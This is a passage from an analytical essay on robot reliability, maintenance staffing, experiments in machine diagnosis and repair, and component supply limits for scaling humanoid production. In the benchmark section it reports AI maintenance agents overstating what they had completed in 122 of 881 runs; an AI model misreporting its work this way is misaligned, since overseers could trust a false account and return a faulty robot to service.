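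AGIBOT's April release gives both a success rate of over 99% and a "downtime loss" of below 4%, which would allow up to 20 lost hours in a 500-hour month. Li also points out that the robots are part of a production system with dozens of workers, so a single malfunction can disrupt the whole line. If ten machines work one after another with no stock of parts between them, and each is available 99% of the time, the line can run only about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$).

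Short trials are better at measuring success rates than breakdowns. CnTechPost's headline describes an eight-hour run without errors, at a stated 310 tablets an hour, or about 2,480 tablets in total. A system with a true success rate of 99.9% would handle that many without a failure only about 8% of the time. The run is therefore fairly good evidence that the robots did better than 99.9% that day, although AGIBOT chose which run to publicise.

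The same run is almost useless for estimating the mean time between failures, the average number of operating hours between one breakdown and the next. If breakdowns happen at random with an average of $M$ hours between them, the chance of running for $t$ hours without one is

$$e^{-t/M}.$$

A robot that breaks down every 50 hours on average would complete an eight-hour run 85% of the time, compared with 99% for one that breaks down every 1,000 hours. To be 95% confident that the average time between breakdowns is at least 1,000 hours, a company would need about 3,000 hours with no breakdown, because a robot that averages 1,000 hours would run that long without one only about 5% of the time ($e^{-3} \approx 0.05$).

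Running 100 robots for 30 hours each would quickly produce 3,000 hours of records, but they would reveal nothing about a gearbox that wears out after 5,000 hours. Engineers can run a joint under heavier loads to make it fail sooner, but they still need some long runs at normal loads to check that the heavier loads cause the same kinds of failure.

Figure has reported 1,250 hours of operation, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, but it describes the failures only as "minimal" and has not published their number. Three failures would mean one about every 400 hours, while thirty would mean one about every 42 hours.

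### Industrial arms and the cells around them

Ordinary robot arms have a much longer record. According to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019), manufacturers claim mean times between failures of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. Arms that average 40,000 hours still need technicians to renew their grease and wiring on schedule. If breakdowns are random, about one in seven of these arms would also break down during a year of 6,000 operating hours.

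Sickler contrasts these claims with a journal study of robot cells in more than 400 factories. A robot cell is the arm together with its conveyors, sensors, tools and other equipment. The cells were out of action 12% of the time and stopped every 87 minutes on average, which implies an average stop of about 12 minutes.

Equipment other than the robot, such as conveyors and paint guns, caused 80% of the stops, and workers fixed three-quarters of those within 12 minutes. Sickler attributes 25% of the robot's own problems to broken parts such as gears and bearings, and 45% to positioning errors, for example after something had bumped the equipment. Program faults, bad sensors and miscellaneous causes made up the rest.

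Sickler's numbers need some caution because he was president of Tend.ai, which sold robot-monitoring software, so he had a reason to emphasise downtime. His percentages are also hard to reconcile with the makers' claims. Broken robot parts would account for 25% of 20% of the 12% downtime, or 0.6% of all time. The longest repairs he mentions take almost three hours. Even if every repair took that long, a cell would have a broken robot about once every 500 hours, which is 80 times as often as the lowest of the makers' figures implies. Older arms, cells with several robots and a broader definition of "broken" might explain some of the difference. Sickler also appears to treat shares of stops as shares of lost time. The exact failure rate is therefore doubtful, but most interruptions plausibly start outside the arm. The one reported fault in the Longcheer livestream also began in the connection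 to other equipment.

AI could probably diagnose many of these faults and correct some in software. But Sickler describes maintenance workers who change the robot's program to compensate for a positioning problem that the program didn't cause, which leads to repeated stops later. An AI that could edit the program but not inspect or straighten a bent fixture might easily make the same mistake.

Humanoids have more parts that can fail than industrial arms do. Interesting Engineering estimates that a full-size humanoid contains 20 to 40 precision reducers of one common type, while a standard industrial arm has six joints. If an arm breaks down every 40,000 hours and every breakdown starts in a joint, each joint fails every 240,000 hours on average. A humanoid with 30 equally good joints would then break down every 8,000 hours, which is still fairly reliable. If humanoids break down much more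 often than that, lighter joints, falls, hands, batteries and designs that engineers have had little time to correct are more likely causes than the extra joints.

### Which parts wear out

Gears and bearings gradually lose metal, and the particles can collect in the grease. A worn joint develops play, so the arm stops in slightly different places each time. It may also vibrate, become noisy or need more motor current for the same movement. On the production line, workers may first notice a crooked weld or a part that no longer fits. A bumped fixture can cause the same defects, so someone has to check both the fixture and the joint before replacing an expensive reducer.

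Cables that run through a joint bend whenever it moves, and the wires inside can break while the insulation still looks sound. The fault may then come and go as the arm moves, which makes it hard to find. At BMW, the Figure 02's forearm failed more than any other part. It had to fit three directions of movement into a small space and get rid of heat, and it contained a circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure removed that board and the moving cables, and connected each motor controller directly to the main computer.

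Figure made its robots more reliable by redesigning the wrist instead of relying on repairs. AI might have produced the new design sooner, but Figure learned which part to redesign by running robots on a production line for months.

A robot's fingertips wear down because they touch every object it handles, and cable-driven fingers can lose tension. The robot then starts to drop things or grip them unevenly. Brooks's claim that nobody has made jointed fingers durable enough for industry is hard to check, because Figure, Agility and AGIBOT have not released failure counts for hands. Loading boxes or tablets also strains a hand much less than years of turning stiff bolts.

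Batteries limit how long a robot can work before it has to recharge or change packs. Interesting Engineering gives a running time of about four hours for NEO, a home robot from 1X, and for the swappable packs in Apptronik's Apollo. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year would drain a four-hour battery about 1,500 times. Lithium-ion cells lose capacity with use, so these stops become more frequent. The lost working hours may never appear in the records as a breakdown.

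Interesting Engineering also notes that no humanoid has been in continuous service for several years, so no maker has multi-year records of joint wear. Companies may replace their models before such records exist. Figure, for example, retired the Figure 02 after the BMW pilot. Agility assumes a five-year life for Digit, but in 2025 it wrote $2.8 million off the value of equipment that consisted mainly of deployed robots. The filing doesn't say which equipment lost value. Sankar suspects that it was older robots leaving service early, which would make five years look optimistic, at least for those models. Estimates of how fast the number of humanoids can grow therefore still depend on a guess about their working life.

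### How many technicians a fleet would need

The effect of breakdowns on staffing can be worked out with assumed numbers. Let $R$ be the number of robots, $H$ the hours each one runs per year, $M$ the mean time between failures, $r$ the technician hours per repair and $W$ the hours a technician works per year. The number of technicians is

$$N = \frac{R \times H \times r}{M \times W}.$$

If 10,000 robots each run 6,000 hours a year, the fleet runs for 60 million hours. With a mean time between failures of 1,000 hours, it would break down 60,000 times a year. If each repair takes one technician four hours, the repairs would take 240,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 133 technicians working 1,800 hours each.

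| Assumed mean time between failures | Repairs per year | Technicians | Robots per technician |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40,000 hours | 1,500 | about 3 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 60,000 | about 133 | 75 |
| 500 hours | 120,000 | about 267 | 38 |
| 50 hours | 1,200,000 | about 2,670 | 4 |

If each robot works 50 hours between repairs, the fleet needs one technician for roughly every four robots. If each four-hour repair starts at once, a robot is available for 50 of every 54 hours, or 93% of the time. A company could therefore accurately report 93% availability while employing thousands of people to maintain its robots. If machines as fast and skilled as the technicians did the repairs instead, they would spend about 8% as many hours on repairs as the fleet spends working.

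Agility's financial plan budgets about $15,000 a year for servicing each Digit, including software, according to Sankar. This is a projection for a future product rather than a repair record. If a technician cost $100,000 a year and the whole budget went on labour, Agility could pay for one technician per six or seven robots, which on the assumptions above corresponds to a breakdown about every 90 hours. Some of the money has to cover parts and software, so Agility must be planning for fewer technician hours than this.

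Short stops could require more people than breakdowns. If each of the 10,000 robots had its own cell and stopped as often as the cells in Sickler's article, clearing the stops would take about 8.3 million hours a year. That is the work of about 4,600 people, or about one for every two robots. In practice, workers who are already on the line clear many of these stops between other tasks. But a factory without people would need another way to clear them, even if its robot arms almost never broke.

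Amazon has about a million warehouse robots, so its staffing is a useful check on these calculations. The company reports that advanced robotics at its new warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, require 30% more employees in reliability, maintenance and engineering. Amazon (2024) announced in its headline that this generation of warehouses has ten times more robotics, but does not define that measure. Maintenance staff per robot would fall by 87% if both comparisons use the same kind of older warehouse and "robotics" means the number of robots, but both conditions are uncertain. An engineering director at Amazon expected that more complicated equipment would require up to three times as many maintenance technicians across the company.

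So total maintenance work can grow while each robot needs less of it. Most of Amazon's robots also have a simpler job than a humanoid, since they drive across flat floors in buildings designed around them, but they still need help. On a visit to an Amazon warehouse, reporters including one from Fortune (2024) saw a worker use a joystick to move a malfunctioning robot. In an interview with Fortune (2025) a year later, the interviewee disagreed that a warehouse with more robots would employ fewer people, partly because a building that handled more orders would have more unusual cases and errors for people to sort out.

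AI could take over controlling robots by joystick, and perhaps much of the work of diagnosing faults. The senior robotics technicians Amazon recruits would be harder to replace. Their job includes planning emergency repairs, lifting up to 49 pounds and staying on their feet for shifts of up to 12 hours.

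## Experiments with machines that diagnose and repair machines

A fleet needs fewer technicians if its robots break down less often or if machines do some of the repairs. Suppose a robot arm's elbow starts to vibrate. Someone or something has to notice the vibration, work out whether the gearbox, the motor or a loose bolt is the cause, order the part, move covers and cables out of the way, fit the part, recalibrate the joint and test it. The first three steps are mostly information work, while the rest need hands and tools, although software can do much of the calibration. Most experiments cover only one or two of these steps, and few use a robot as the broken machine.

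### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Software can handle a fault on its own if the fix requires only software. By 2018 Facebook had programs that repaired common failures in its network devices and alerted a technician when they could not, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). The most urgent repairs waited only minutes on average. Similar programs could recover a robot's crashed controller but could not repair a worn gearbox.

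Some faults are visible only from outside the machine. *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, reports a 35-day trial of an autonomous inspection robot at a fusion facility. Cheaper robots may miss simple signs of a fault. Meta's inventory robots have grayscale cameras that cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED.

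Finding the cause of a fault usually means combining several kinds of records. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 141 maintenance questions about data-centre cooling equipment. The agents could search 2.3 million sensor readings, lists of known failure types and 4,200 records of past maintenance jobs. One task was to forecast a chiller's energy use. The correct response was that the data did not allow a forecast, because the chiller had been switched off.

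OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed 65% of the tasks. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from 59% to 66% when the researchers let the specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification. Maverick also graded the answers, so the scores call for some caution, though the researchers chose it because its grades agreed well with human experts' grades. GPT-4.1 fell to 38% when it had to plan all its steps in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. That makes sense for diagnosis, where one reading often determines what to check next.

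Two smaller models each completed 18 of 22 tasks that required matching failures to sensors, but of 36 work-order tasks, one completed only 2 and the other only 7. Results also depended heavily on the equipment. In further tests, agents had near-perfect results on 42 questions from a system in live industrial use, but completed only 27% of 15 questions about compressor faults on metro trains.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) examines a later, 467-question version of the test and finds that failures cluster in tasks that require counting across documents, combining data from several sources or working out how pieces of equipment are related. Companies could make these tasks easier by organising their records better.

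A more worrying error is a false report of success. In 881 recorded runs, Patel and colleagues found 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed. A maintenance agent that did this could send a robot back to work with the same fault, so the final test should not rely on the agent's account.

The benchmark scores answers to questions, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms an AI would raise while monitoring a fleet. Even a low false alarm rate could create a lot of work. In the earlier example, 10,000 robots have 60,000 breakdowns a year. If they are humanoids with 30 joints each, and every breakdown is caused by a joint, about 1,150 of the 300,000 joints would fail each week. A monitoring system that flagged 90% of these joints a week ahead, and wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy ones, would raise about 1,000 correct alarms and 6,000 false ones.

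A technician who opened every flagged joint would find nothing wrong in six out of seven, and a robot that replaced every flagged joint would remove thousands of good ones. But the robot could first move the suspect joint slowly through its range and record the motor current, which takes a few minutes and uses no parts. The savings from failure prediction therefore depend on how many failures the system catches, how many false alarms it raises, and the cost of checking them.

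### Remote repairs inside a fusion reactor

The Joint European Torus (JET), a ring-shaped fusion reactor in Oxfordshire, provides the most detailed evidence on physical repair. *Experiences from the First Ever Remote Handling Operations at JET* (Rolfe, 1999) describes a 1998 refit, when the inside of the reactor was so radioactive that a worker would have received a year's permitted dose in an hour. Operators sent in MASCOT, a two-armed manipulator on a long jointed boom. A person controlled it throughout by moving a matching pair of arms in the control room. Motors in those arms pushed back, so the operator could feel what MASCOT touched.

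In 15 weeks the teams handled more than 450 components. They removed all 144 modules of the divertor, the part of the reactor that removes impurities, and installed 192 new ones. Engineers had designed the modules for this kind of handling. The bolts stayed attached to the modules, slots in the supporting structure aligned each module, and a gripper could handle the electrical plugs.

Rolfe judged that many tasks took about as long as they would have by hand. The recorded rates are less flattering for most of the tasks he compared:

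| Task | Remote | By hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inspecting the whole vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Surveying the divertor in three dimensions | 32 hours | 20 hours (estimate) |
| Inner wall tiles | 2.1 an hour | 5 an hour |
| Replacing small electrical sockets | 4 an hour | 8 an hour (estimate) |
| Installing divertor modules | 0.55 an hour | 0.38 an hour |

The module rates are for two different designs, so they don't show that MASCOT was faster than people at the same job. The manual rates for tiles, sockets and modules are also for one team, while JET usually had two working at once. Working at half the speed of a person might be acceptable if the machine ran unattended, but each shift needed four people to run the equipment. Two eight-hour shifts a day, six days a week, come to about 1,440 hours of operation. With four people per shift, that is roughly 13 hours of staff time per component,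 not counting preparation.

The unplanned work is more informative about ordinary repairs. Ten extra tasks came up after the operation began, and the teams completed all of them. In one, a microwave guide would not come loose because its bracket had bent. The team spent three days preparing levers, a lamp and an inspection scope, then found the bend and relieved the strain. In another, the team had to clean two windows 1.75 metres below the surface of the divertor, through a slot 12 millimetres wide. They designed a long vacuum nozzle and had everything ready in nine days.

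This is good evidence for Binder's view that machines could already do skilled physical work under competent control, because the tasks included problems nobody had rehearsed and the manipulator long predates modern AI. The evidence also fits Brooks's emphasis on touch, since the operators used force feedback.

JET also needed extensive preparation. The 1998 work used more than 100 special tools and 390 written procedures. A later refit replaced more than 4,000 components over 18 months and required more than 350 new tools, according to *JET*, a page by RACE, the robotics centre that grew out of this work. JET was the only machine of its kind, but a factory could spread the cost of such tools over thousands of identical robots.

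People still controlled the work long after 1998. *Remote Handling at JET*, by Owen and Skilton, describes booms that could drive themselves along a set path after an operator had checked it in a virtual model. The control room usually had six operators, and the systems were not yet capable of fully autonomous work. AI could plausibly write procedures and check paths. Replacing the person who feels for a jammed bolt is much harder, and neither account includes a test of this.

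### Swapping cables and batteries

Data centres have large numbers of similar machines in regular rows, which should make the machines easier to service than a mixed fleet of robots. Meta has been testing two double-armed robots from Watney Robotics on network cabling in Iowa since June 2025, TechRepublic reports. It is also testing an arm that switches servers off and on, and machines from ABB that push loose components back into place. The cabling robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision, and it is unclear how often the supervisor has to take over.

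One Meta worker guessed that a successful cable-swapping robot could remove up to 80% of the workload in some jobs, but Meta's robots do not yet work well enough. The company has acknowledged internally that they cannot handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the industry had many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

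Meta's robots apparently work on ordinary equipment. The Japanese company SoftBank instead has a new server rack with no cables between the parts, so that robots can install servers, inspect them and swap faulty units (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Microsoft Research is designing hardware and software together for robots that handle optical connectors and clean optical fibres. Its researchers do not think a humanoid body or a hand-like gripper suits most of these tasks, and they describe their work as at "the very start of this journey", according to Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres*.

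Humanoids can already replace one of their own parts. The Chinese company UBTECH claims that its Walker S2 can swap its battery within three minutes without human help. The robot has two batteries, so it can run on one while it changes the other. China Daily's *Humanoid robot Walker S2 launches autonomous battery swapping* (2025) mentions a standardised quick-change compartment, so engineers designed this part for the robot to handle.

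A robot with a four-hour battery would spend 75 hours a year on about 1,500 battery swaps, which is a small loss of working time. But if 99% of swaps worked, 15 a year would fail, and a failure when the robot's second battery was nearly empty might leave it without power.

A battery swap also avoids most of the difficulties of a repair. The part to replace and its location are known in advance, the new pack is in a fixed place, and no joint needs recalibrating. Battery swaps are therefore convincing evidence that robots can do scheduled replacements of parts that engineers have made accessible, but fairly weak evidence that they can repair a broken wrist.

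### Robots that replace their own modules

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University built robots out of identical bars that can lengthen and shorten (*Robot Metabolism*, 2024). Each bar, which they call a Truss Link, is 28 centimetres long when contracted and has a magnetic connector at each end. Six bars can form a pyramid that moves by toppling over. Adding a seventh bar as a walking stick makes the pyramid about two-thirds faster down a slope.

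In the repair experiment, the robot replaced this seventh bar. It first attached itself to a spare lying nearby. The old bar then contracted, pulled in its magnets and rolled away down the slope. The robot toppled twice to get into position, picked up the spare and was walking again a little over six minutes after the start.

A person controlled all of the physical experiments through a keyboard, partly by triggering movements the researchers had programmed in advance. The bars had been made for this kind of connection, and picking up the spare required a slope. Other manoeuvres often failed. After the researchers had finished adjusting the set-up, one robot's attempts to help loose bars form a new pyramid succeeded three times out of ten.

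The researchers had also programmed the bars to let go when their batteries ran low, and they triggered this routine to release the "dead" bar. A bar with a jammed motor or a completely flat battery might not have been able to pull in its magnets. The broken parts at JET were harder to remove. One bolt needed 90% more torque to loosen than the workers had used to tighten it, and some modules had partly bonded to their support. A useful repair robot has to remove stuck parts, which the Columbia experiment did not test.

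Robots could also repair each other, so a broken arm would not have to fix itself. An early example from JET falls between self-repair and repair by another robot. During the 1998 refit, a wiring fault stopped a camera arm in a position that trapped the boom inside the reactor. The operators used MASCOT, on the end of the same boom, to push the arm back into place. World Nuclear News' *Twin robots practice rescuing each other in fusion machine* describes how JET's operators have more recently used two MASCOTs to practise having one robot rescue the other. Here too, people control the robots, and a rescue gets a robot out without necessarily repairing it.

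### Replacing a whole joint

Engineers can make repairs much easier for a robot by choosing which parts it replaces. To repair the inside of a joint, a technician may have to open a seal, clean out the grease, remove a bearing and set the gears to a clearance of micrometres. If the joint is a sealed unit, a robot could unplug it, undo a few bolts, lift it out and fit another. Pins or slots can hold the new unit in the right position, and the maker can calibrate its sensor beforehand. JET's divertor used the same principle. The alignment of its tiles depended on how accurately the factory had cut them, so MASCOT did not have to adjust each one.

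The broken joint still needs repair, but that work can move to a depot. When the JET team found an incorrectly wired new module, MASCOT removed it and the two modules next to it. A person then corrected the wiring by hand outside the reactor, and MASCOT put all three back. Two parts did not fit because people had shaped the surrounding sheet metal by hand during earlier work, so MASCOT removed those too, and people trimmed them outside.

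Swapping units can therefore raise availability without reducing the total work. If a robot breaks down every 50 hours, half-hour swaps would raise its availability from 93% to 99%, but a four-hour repair at the depot would bring the total work per breakdown to four and a half hours. But a depot is easier to automate than a factory floor, because every joint can arrive in the same fixture, with good lighting and the right tools beside it.

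Such a system also needs spare parts. The fleet of 10,000 humanoids would need 60,000 joint swaps a year. If each joint spends 30 days in transport and repair, about 4,900 would be at the depot or on the way at any time, less than 2% of the joints in the fleet. If the owner threw the broken joints away instead, the fleet would need 60,000 new joints a year, enough to build 2,000 humanoids. Replacing the robots themselves every five years would take about the same number of joints, so throwing broken ones away would double the demand for new joints.

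Replacing larger units than necessary can greatly increase the amount of new hardware that maintenance requires. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) models a one-megawatt cluster in orbit that robots maintain without a crew. It would need about 70 replacements a year for failed or worn-out units. If the robots upgraded its computers every four years by replacing whole nodes instead of the cartridges inside them, the planned mass of new hardware would increase about tenfold. The cluster does not exist, and launches make mass unusually expensive, but a factory that discards a whole joint because of a faulty sensor also wastes working hardware, on a smaller scale.

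Smaller replaceable units save material but need more connectors, which can also fail. Both faults that seriously interrupted work with JET's boom in 1998 were broken circuits in wiring with 15,000 connections. The best size for a unit depends on how scarce its parts are, how often each part fails and how skilled the repair robot is. Better robot hands would save labour, and they would also save parts by allowing smaller units.

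### Technicians who follow an AI's instructions

Until robots can do the physical steps, AI could do the diagnosis and tell a person which part to fit and how. iPhone in Canada's *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (2026) reports that Meta is developing such tools. Meta's technicians worry that the company will replace experienced troubleshooters with lower-paid "smart hands", entry-level workers who follow an AI's instructions when a robot gets stuck. But TechRepublic reports that Meta says it needs more skilled workers and has started programmes to train thousands of electricians, mechanics and plumbers a year.

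The time that AI diagnosis can save depends on how much of a repair is spent on diagnosis. Suppose a four-hour repair consists of 1.5 hours of diagnosis and 2.5 hours of physical work. Instant, correct diagnosis would cut the repair to 2.5 hours, and a fleet that needed 133 technicians would need 83. Better diagnosis could not save any more time, although good instructions might speed up the physical work. Project Fetch offers some indirect support, since beginners worked faster with Claude's help, but they were programming a working robot rather than repairing a broken one.

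AI may shorten training more than it shortens repairs. If a fleet doubles every year and the number of robots per technician stays the same, the number of technicians has to double too. At least half of them would then always have less than a year's experience. An AI that let a new worker replace a joint after a few weeks of training would remove a serious obstacle to that growth, even if every repair took as long as before.

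JET divided the work along similar lines without AI. Its on-call engineers learned to trace a fault to a replaceable unit, which they had spares for, without having to find the broken component inside it. Operators also followed written procedures, later through software that made them confirm each step. This worked well for planned tasks. For unplanned tasks, Rolfe gives much of the credit to experienced staff, who could inspect the problem and try different explanations.

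An entry-level worker would struggle to do that, or to notice that the AI had misidentified the faulty part. The worker might replace a good joint, find the fault still there and then replace the next joint. A sensible trial would give the same faults to experienced technicians, beginners with AI and beginners without it, and measure wrong parts replaced and repeat breakdowns as well as minutes per repair.

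## Counts of factories, workers and parts for building robots

Better maintenance keeps existing robots working, but a fleet can grow only as fast as factories make new ones. Denain and Rivière estimated that rate for Epoch AI by counting the floor space, workers and parts that robot production uses. They published their estimate in April 2026, and some of their numbers have changed since.

### How many robots factories make now

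| Robot type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output, 2022–2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Denain and Rivière doubt this trend will continue, because doubling output is far easier from a few hundred robots than from 500,000. The research and marketing demand behind most sales could also disappear long before factories need the machines. They still give the trend some weight because makers have hardly begun to invest in automated production lines.

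Quadruped output is a better guide. It rose from a few thousand to 81,000 because customers use the machines for inspection and security, and because Chinese makers undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Robot arm output grows by only about 9% a year, although China's factory boom in the 2010s ended a long plateau.

Humanoid robot shipments have kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same 2025 total as the table. The firm's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of this year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Counterpoint's third-quarter figure as more than 16,000. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000,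 more than three times the 2025 total.

Shipments averaged 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so the rise to 16,000 corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months. One quarter of data is too little to establish a slowdown, but this figure is consistent with Denain and Rivière's assumption that the doubling time will lengthen to about nine months by the end of 2027.

Other trackers give different totals. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, including 8,400 from AGIBOT, compared with Counterpoint Research's figure of 9,700 for AGIBOT. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000 from the research firm Omdia. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) cites 14,400 for Chinese makers alone, or about 80% of the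 worldwide total, which implies a total of about 18,000. These differences matter little for scaling. If output doubles every six months, starting from 13,000 robots instead of 18,000 causes a delay of less than three months.

Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, or roughly 4,000 robots together. At their 2025 rate, makers of robot arms would have produced about 285,000 arms in the same six months. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, probably because "commercial" includes work such as performing and greeting visitors. According to IT之家, most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, while factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept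 stage. The orders are real and give suppliers a reason to expand, but they are weak evidence of how many humanoids employers would buy as workers.

### Floor space and construction time

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière therefore think a hurried robot factory in China would take six to nine months, compared with the usual ten to twelve. In most Western countries they expect two years or more, though converting a car plant there would take only six to ten months. Ford took eight to ten months to switch a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric cars.

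But Ford replaced one kind of car with another, and its suppliers already knew how to make most of the parts. Tesla is trying a harder conversion, from cars to humanoid robots, in the Fremont building where it used to make the Model S and Model X. Interesting Engineering reports that in July 2026 the company was still installing its first production lines there and had not disclosed any finished robots from them. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told investors that everything on the robot was new and that no supply chain for it existed. Six to ten months may be a fair estimate for refitting the building, but it doesn't include the time needed to debug a new product and find suppliers for its parts.

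To work out how much floor space ten million humanoids a year would need, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, Agility's factory. It covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility's stated target is 10,000 robots a year. They assumed that the factory would reach 60% of this:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 10{,}000}{70{,}000} \approx 0.09 \text{ robots per square foot per year.}$$

Building ten million robots would then take about 110 million square feet (ten square kilometres) of factory space, equal to twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

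RoboFab has never come near this density. It currently builds 150 to 500 robots a year, a fortieth to a twelfth of the assumed 6,000. At its actual density, building ten million robots a year would take 1.4 to 4.7 billion square feet, or roughly 250 to 850 Texas-sized factories.

That would be a poor forecast, because RoboFab is probably short of orders. Agility shipped only about 150 robots in 2025, according to a competitor's share prospectus cited by Interesting Engineering. The output of an almost idle factory doesn't show how much its floor space could produce. Car plants, which make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot per year, provide some independent support for the higher figure. A humanoid is much smaller than a car, although it has far more precise joints to assemble and test. The estimate is believable, but it is based on a company's target and an analogy. Chinese plants could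 provide a better one. AGIBOT had built 20,000 robots by September, Global Times reports, and shipped robots in the first half of the year at nearly twice RoboFab's target rate. Dividing its output by its floor space would give a density based on actual production.

### Workers

Building one of Tesla's largest factories takes about 2,000 people, so twenty would take 40,000. Denain and Rivière expect that running them would take 40,000 workers if the plants resemble battery factories and 80,000 to 120,000 if they resemble car plants. They think most of these workers could train during the year of construction, because few of the jobs need advanced skills.

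RoboFab's plan suggests a much larger number. The plan is for 500 staff in 70,000 square feet, and the same ratio over 110 million square feet gives almost 790,000 people. Denain and Rivière mention that this is above the range for car plants and expect large factories to need fewer people per robot. But it is more than six times the top of their range, which is a lot to expect economies of scale alone to make up. Even with 790,000 workers, the factory would make about 13 robots per worker each year, so the labour required would not make it pointless. Hiring and training that many people within a year would, however, be much harder than finding 120,000.

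Both figures cover only the plants that make finished robots. They exclude the people who grind gears, wind motors and calibrate sensors at suppliers.

### The limit from reducers

With enough factories and staff, output depends on whichever part runs out first. For each part, the limit is the number that suppliers make in a year divided by the number in one robot:

$$\text{robots per year} = \min_i \left(\frac{\text{yearly output of part } i}{\text{number of part } i \text{ in each robot}}\right).$$

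Most parts are plentiful. Suppliers make about seven billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of those cameras. Reducers are much scarcer. Humanoids use planetary reducers in heavily loaded joints, such as those in the thighs, and often use cycloidal reducers in the elbows. Strain wave gears are more compact and fit into wrists and fingers.

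Suppliers make about three million planetary reducers a year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. They also make about two million cycloidal reducers, and at four per robot these happen to run out at 500,000 too. Denain and Rivière did the same calculation for other parts:

| Part | Humanoids a year from current supply | Quadrupeds a year from current supply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
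| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders (joint position sensors) | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Each figure applies only if one type of robot gets the world's entire supply. For example, 81,000 quadrupeds with four planetary reducers each would use about 324,000 reducers, leaving enough for 446,000 humanoids. Robot arms also compete for reducers. Factories make 570,000 arms a year, with about 3.4 million joints in total, and will keep making them even if humanoids become popular. If other customers kept half of the cycloidal reducers, the limit would fall to 250,000 humanoids.

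The count of parts per robot is also uncertain. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly cheap design with about 22 reducers. Interesting Engineering expects each robot to need 20 to 40 strain wave gears and about as many planetary reducers. At 20 planetary reducers per robot, current supply would be enough for only 150,000 robots. But trackers count some machines without legs as humanoids. The Chinese company Galbot sells one with two arms on wheels, which needs no gearboxes for thighs, knees or ankles. Makers could respond to a shortage by building more robots like it.

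The limit of 500,000 was about thirty times actual output in 2025, but it is only nine times the 2026 output of 54,000 robots. If output keeps doubling every seven to nine months, humanoid makers will reach today's limit during 2028, even without a sudden jump in demand. Suppliers therefore already need to be building new reducer lines.

### Why better hands make the shortage worse

The cheap design behind these limits has no dexterous hands, which could add many actuators (motors with their gearing and sensors). McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and another 50 in its newest hands. Denain and Rivière put the number at roughly 50 in each hand, and estimate that designs with such hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot.

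Finger joints need much smaller gears than thighs do, so they would use strain wave gears rather than planetary reducers. The current supply of about 12 million strain wave gears a year is enough for a million robots with 12 each. If every hand actuator also needed one, it would be enough for about 190,000 robots with 50 hand actuators each, or 107,000 with 100. Cable-driven fingers or other small gears could reduce this demand. But the limit could also be lower, because existing suppliers may have little equipment for making gears that small.

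Denain and Rivière doubt that this will slow growth much. Warehouses and light manufacturing can use robots with simple grippers, and better software has repeatedly made up for crude hardware. Their view seems right for moving boxes but less certain for repairs. If repair robots turn out to need good hands, a fleet that maintains itself will depend more on scarce small gears than one maintained by people.

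The 500,000 limit is for new robots only, but spare parts also take a share of production. If owners threw broken joints away, a million robots like those in the earlier fleet example would use six million reducers a year, enough for 270,000 new robots.

### How suppliers could make more

A reducer factory is easier to copy than a chip factory because its tolerances are micrometres rather than nanometres and it needs no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, in line with suppliers' current plans. With a surge, they think it could rise 10 to 30 times. They point to Chinese firms that accept low profits, invest aggressively and operate in the same industrial clusters as their customers, which lets them improve designs quickly.

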